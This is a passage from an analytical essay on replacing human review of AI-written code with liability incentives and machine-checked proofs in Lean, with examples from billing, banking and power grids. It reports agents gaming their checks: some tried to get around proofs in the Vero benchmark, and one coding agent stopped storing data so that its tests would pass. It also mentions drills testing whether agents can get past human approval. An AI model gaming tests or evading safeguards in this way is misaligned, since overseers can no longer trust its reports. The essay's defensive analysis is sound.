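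The incentive to review weakens quickly if the manufacturer pays for less of the damage. If victims win compensation for only a third of it, the review saves the manufacturer about €333, which is less than the review costs. The rules on disclosure and presumed defects should help, because they make valid claims easier to win. A supplier with €2 million in assets can't pay a €10 million claim, so liability beyond its assets gives it no further reason to be careful. Insurance would cover the victims, but it encourages careful review only if the insurer charges careless companies more. A utility can insist on both insurance and evidence of testing before it buys.

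So the reply is reasonably strong where a defect would visibly injure people or flood their homes, but weak where it would mainly cause outages. It also supports effective checks, which need not include human reading. If an agent's tests caught more of the dangerous defects than a human reviewer for the same money, liability would push manufacturers towards the tests.

Regulators and customers could make false approvals harder to hide by asking how often reviewers catch planted defects. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a similar check, which is to test regularly whether agents can get past safeguards, including human approval. In a drill with the real pump disconnected, the utility could have an agent request the five-second stopping time and see whether the engineer on duty refuses.

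## Machine-checked proof in place of reading code

The utility's 30-second limit on stopping times protects the water main only if no part of the program can bypass it. Testers can try thousands of commands but not all of them, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Few companies have tried it because it has always been slow and specialized.

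Leonardo de Moura argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that AI is making proof practical. De Moura created Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, and works at AWS. Under his proposal, an agent delivers its code with a proof that the code meets the specification. A checking program of a few thousand lines, short enough for people to read completely, then confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones, so it doesn't matter how the agent found the proof. People review the specification but don't need to read the code or the proof.

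The argument for machine-checked proof is partly that review and testing miss too much. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, survived two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of people. Tests can rest on the same wrong assumptions as the code, whereas a proof has to hold even for inputs that nobody thought of. But a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, so replacing code review with proof depends on people getting the specification right.

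### What the reviewer has to notice

Suppose a bank asks an agent for a program that sorts the day's payments by amount, and the specification is "the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The agent could prove this in a line or two, and the checker would correctly accept the proof, even though the program loses every payment.

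The specification must also require that each item appear as many times in the output as in the input. If it required only that the same amounts appear in both lists, a program given $50, $20 and $50 could return $20 and $50, losing one payment.

With both requirements in place, a proof can cover lists of any length. Suppose the program builds an ordered list by inserting one payment at a time into its place. The agent proves that inserting a payment keeps the list in order and adds that payment and nothing else. The empty list is correct, so the list is correct after one payment, then after two, and so on.

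Even this specification may not be what the bank needs, because it lets the two $50 payments come out in either order. If both draw on an account that can cover only one, their order determines which bill goes unpaid. Someone who knows the bank's payment rules would ask about this, while an expert in proofs might not.

The reviewer therefore has to look for bad programs that would also meet the specification, and an agent can help with the search. The reviewer also has to watch for assumptions that can never be true, because anything can be proved from them. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which an AI system translated a deliberately false statement into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The system declared x a whole number, and no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable.

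Agents often write the specification as well. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Its translations were valid Lean 89.5% of the time but had the right meaning only 60.5% of the time. In another study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications. *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives more examples of Lean accepting a proof that differs from the human text it was supposed to express.

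As a shortcut, De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. The electricity company could write a tiny model of its meter, a counter that goes up by one for each unit and returns to zero after 99,999. The billing program would have to work out the number of units from the opening and closing readings. The agent's faulty rule would fail because it bills 80 units when a meter starts at 99,800, counts 280 units and ends at 80.

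The attempt would also show that the original program assumes customers use fewer than 100,000 units between readings, because a meter that counts exactly 100,000 returns to where it started. But it wouldn't reveal that the model leaves out meter replacements. The original program could pass its proof and still bill a customer for 51,930 units instead of 280 after an engineer replaced the meter.

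### What proofs used to cost

The best-known precedent is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), it had 8,700 lines of C as of 2009, and proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is half a person-day per line of C. At that rate, proving the 30,000 lines that agents might write for a team of ten in one day would take 15,000 person-days.

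CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine instructions it produces behave as the C program should. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). They seem to have been worth the effort for the parts they covered. When researchers tested CompCert with random programs in 2011, they found no bugs in the verified optimization stages but did find some in an unverified part.

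Amazon chose a cheaper method for Cedar, which decides whether a user may take an action such as opening a customer record. Its engineers proved properties of a simple model of Cedar in Lean, then compared the model with the production code on millions of random inputs. The proofs cover only the model, so the evidence that the production code behaves the same way comes from testing. Amazon doesn't seem to have published what the proofs cost.

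### How far AI has lowered the cost

Anthropic's machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in September 2026, is strong evidence that agents can do this work. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and mathematicians expected to need years to put the proof into a form that a computer could check. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed when the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after getting a shared map of which theorems were still unproved.

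According to Anthropic's technical write-up, people occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. This is de Moura's proposal at its best, since nobody has to read 13 million lines to know what they prove. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to do the same work by hand, thinks the result shows nothing new about mathematics but a great deal about what such methods can now do.

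Software is a harder case in one respect. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem could follow Wiles's proof of a one-line statement that mathematicians had agreed on for centuries, whereas a new billing system has a much longer specification and no existing proof.

Agents can now solve nearly all the existing test problems that involve short programs with ready-made specifications. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on Claude Fable 5, which proved or disproved the statement in each of the 189 tasks in the benchmark VERINA. They then built a harder test from programs in Rust, a language common in systems software. A proof about such a program must account for details that mathematicians can ignore. For instance, if a bank stores a balance in cents as a 32-bit number, the largest balance it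 can record is just under $43 million.

Given half an hour per statement, the agents proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements about these programs (52.7%). A perfect system might not reach 100%, because Ganguly and colleagues also asked for false statements when they built the test.

Whole projects are even harder to prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 software projects with fixed specifications, requiring both the code and the proofs within 90 minutes. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the requirements but completed only 27 projects. Any unproved requirement could hide a bug. Requirements that the output account for all the inputs, like the second half of the sorting specification, failed most often, 47.1% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, since GPT-5.5 is no longer among the strongest.

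Some agents also tried to cheat. Among the requirements that the best agent left unfinished, the grader rejected 14% because the agent had tried to get around the proof. Both research teams fixed the specifications in advance so that agents couldn't make them easier, and operators should do the same.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies these methods to existing software. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs.

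The simple specification in that project helps to explain the speed. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program had to finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Anthropic didn't need to know what each library was for, because a crash is a fault in any library. The specification didn't cover whether the output was correct, so a billing program could meet it and still get every bill wrong.

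### Can people rely on the checker?

A small checker can still have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean had a soundness bug, which can let a false statement through, and advises people to run further tests before relying on AI-written proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a related exploit. Lean's ordinary evaluator treated a piece of text as empty, while its faster compiled code returned a whole sentence. The researchers used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers finished fixing the problem within five days.

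Operators have reasonable defences. Slides from Lean (2026) point out that programmers have written independent checkers for Lean in several languages, and that disagreements between them expose bugs. An operator can also reject any proof that relies on more than Lean's standard assumptions, which would probably have stopped the trick with the compiled code. Bugs in the checker are a much smaller worry than bad specifications, because one repair protects everybody who uses the checker, while each company has to find the gaps in its own specifications.

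### What a proof leaves open

A missing requirement can make a correct proof useless. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by having it stop storing the data. The changed database passed the tests, and it would also have been proved correct if the specification had covered only the answers to queries.

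Proofs also rest on assumptions about everything around the program. Kim Morrison, a colleague of de Moura's, had Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original, for files under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another Claude agent tried to break the program. The agent ran 105 million tests and found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need. It also crashed the part of the program that opens archives, which nobody had verified, with a 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes.

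This is a very good result for the verified code, and it shows where to look for the remaining faults. Proving properties of the finished machine code requires fewer assumptions, because a compiler bug can't invalidate the proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof of this kind for a complete Linux program on ordinary x86 processors. Such a proof still assumes that the processor works as its manual describes.

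When an agent writes a separate mathematical model of a program, the model may not match the program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model of ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, that kept outdated votes where the real code overwrites them. In the same set of tests, AI-written models scored near 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real systems.

Timing needs its own specification. The sorting program that inserts payments one by one meets both requirements, but it may compare each payment with all the earlier ones. For ten million payments that is up to 50 trillion comparisons, or nearly 14 hours at a billion a second, so the bank could miss its overnight deadline with a fully verified program. The risk is realistic because some agents in *Vero* replaced efficient methods with slower ones that were easier to prove. A proof of correct answers would also miss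 a fault like Microsoft's, which appeared only under heavy load. De Moura replies that people can specify timing too, for instance by requiring encryption to take the same time for every key, but this requires a detailed model of the hardware.

De Moura also claims that companies can combine verified parts and know that the whole is sound. A commenter in a regulator's forum thread on the essay calls this a mistake. Suppose two programs share a cable that can carry 100 megawatts, and each has a correct proof that it never draws more than 60. Together they can still draw 120 and overload the cable. De Moura's claim holds if the shared specification includes the cable's limit, but someone has to know that the programs share the cable.

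Finally, people and agents can act outside the verified program. A proof that the software never energizes a line while a crew is registered there doesn't protect a crew that nobody registered. Similarly, verifying the database software would not have protected PocketOS's data from the commands that deleted it.

### What a bank or a grid could specify today

| Part of the system | Requirement | What the proof would not cover |
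|---|---|---|
| Bank ledger | A transfer takes the amount from one account, adds it to another and changes nothing else | Whether the customer meant to pay |
| Customer records | Only the customer and authorized staff can open a record | Whether the list of staff is right |
| Programs that read outside messages | No message can crash the program | Whether it responds sensibly to a valid message |
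| Breaker control | No command energizes a line with a registered crew | Missing registrations and stuck breakers |

All four requirements are short, and people in the business can judge them without reading code. The access rules are the least speculative, because Amazon's storage service already uses automatic solvers, a simpler kind of proof tool, about a billion times a day in its security controls, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. *Vero* includes a small bank ledger, with requirements such as that a new account starts at zero. But a real ledger handles many transfers at once, and *Vero* mostly leaves out programs that do several things at the same time. Verifying such programs is possible but takes more expert help. De Moura points to a tool called Veil that has verified the rules by which groups of servers reach agreement.

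Other parts have no usable specification. A bank can't define fraud precisely enough to prove that a program detects it. A grid operator can state that the frequency must stay close to 50 or 60 hertz, but the frequency depends on power stations, weather and customers as well as code. In old systems whose rules are recorded only in the code, staff would first have to work out the rules.

Reviewing specifications takes time too. The projects in *Vero* have an average of 63 requirements, so at five minutes per requirement a reviewer would need more than five hours per project. But agents could then rewrite the billing program every week without anyone repeating the review, as long as each version came with a valid proof. The company would need its experts again when it installed six-digit meters, because the old specification would then be wrong but the old proof would still pass.
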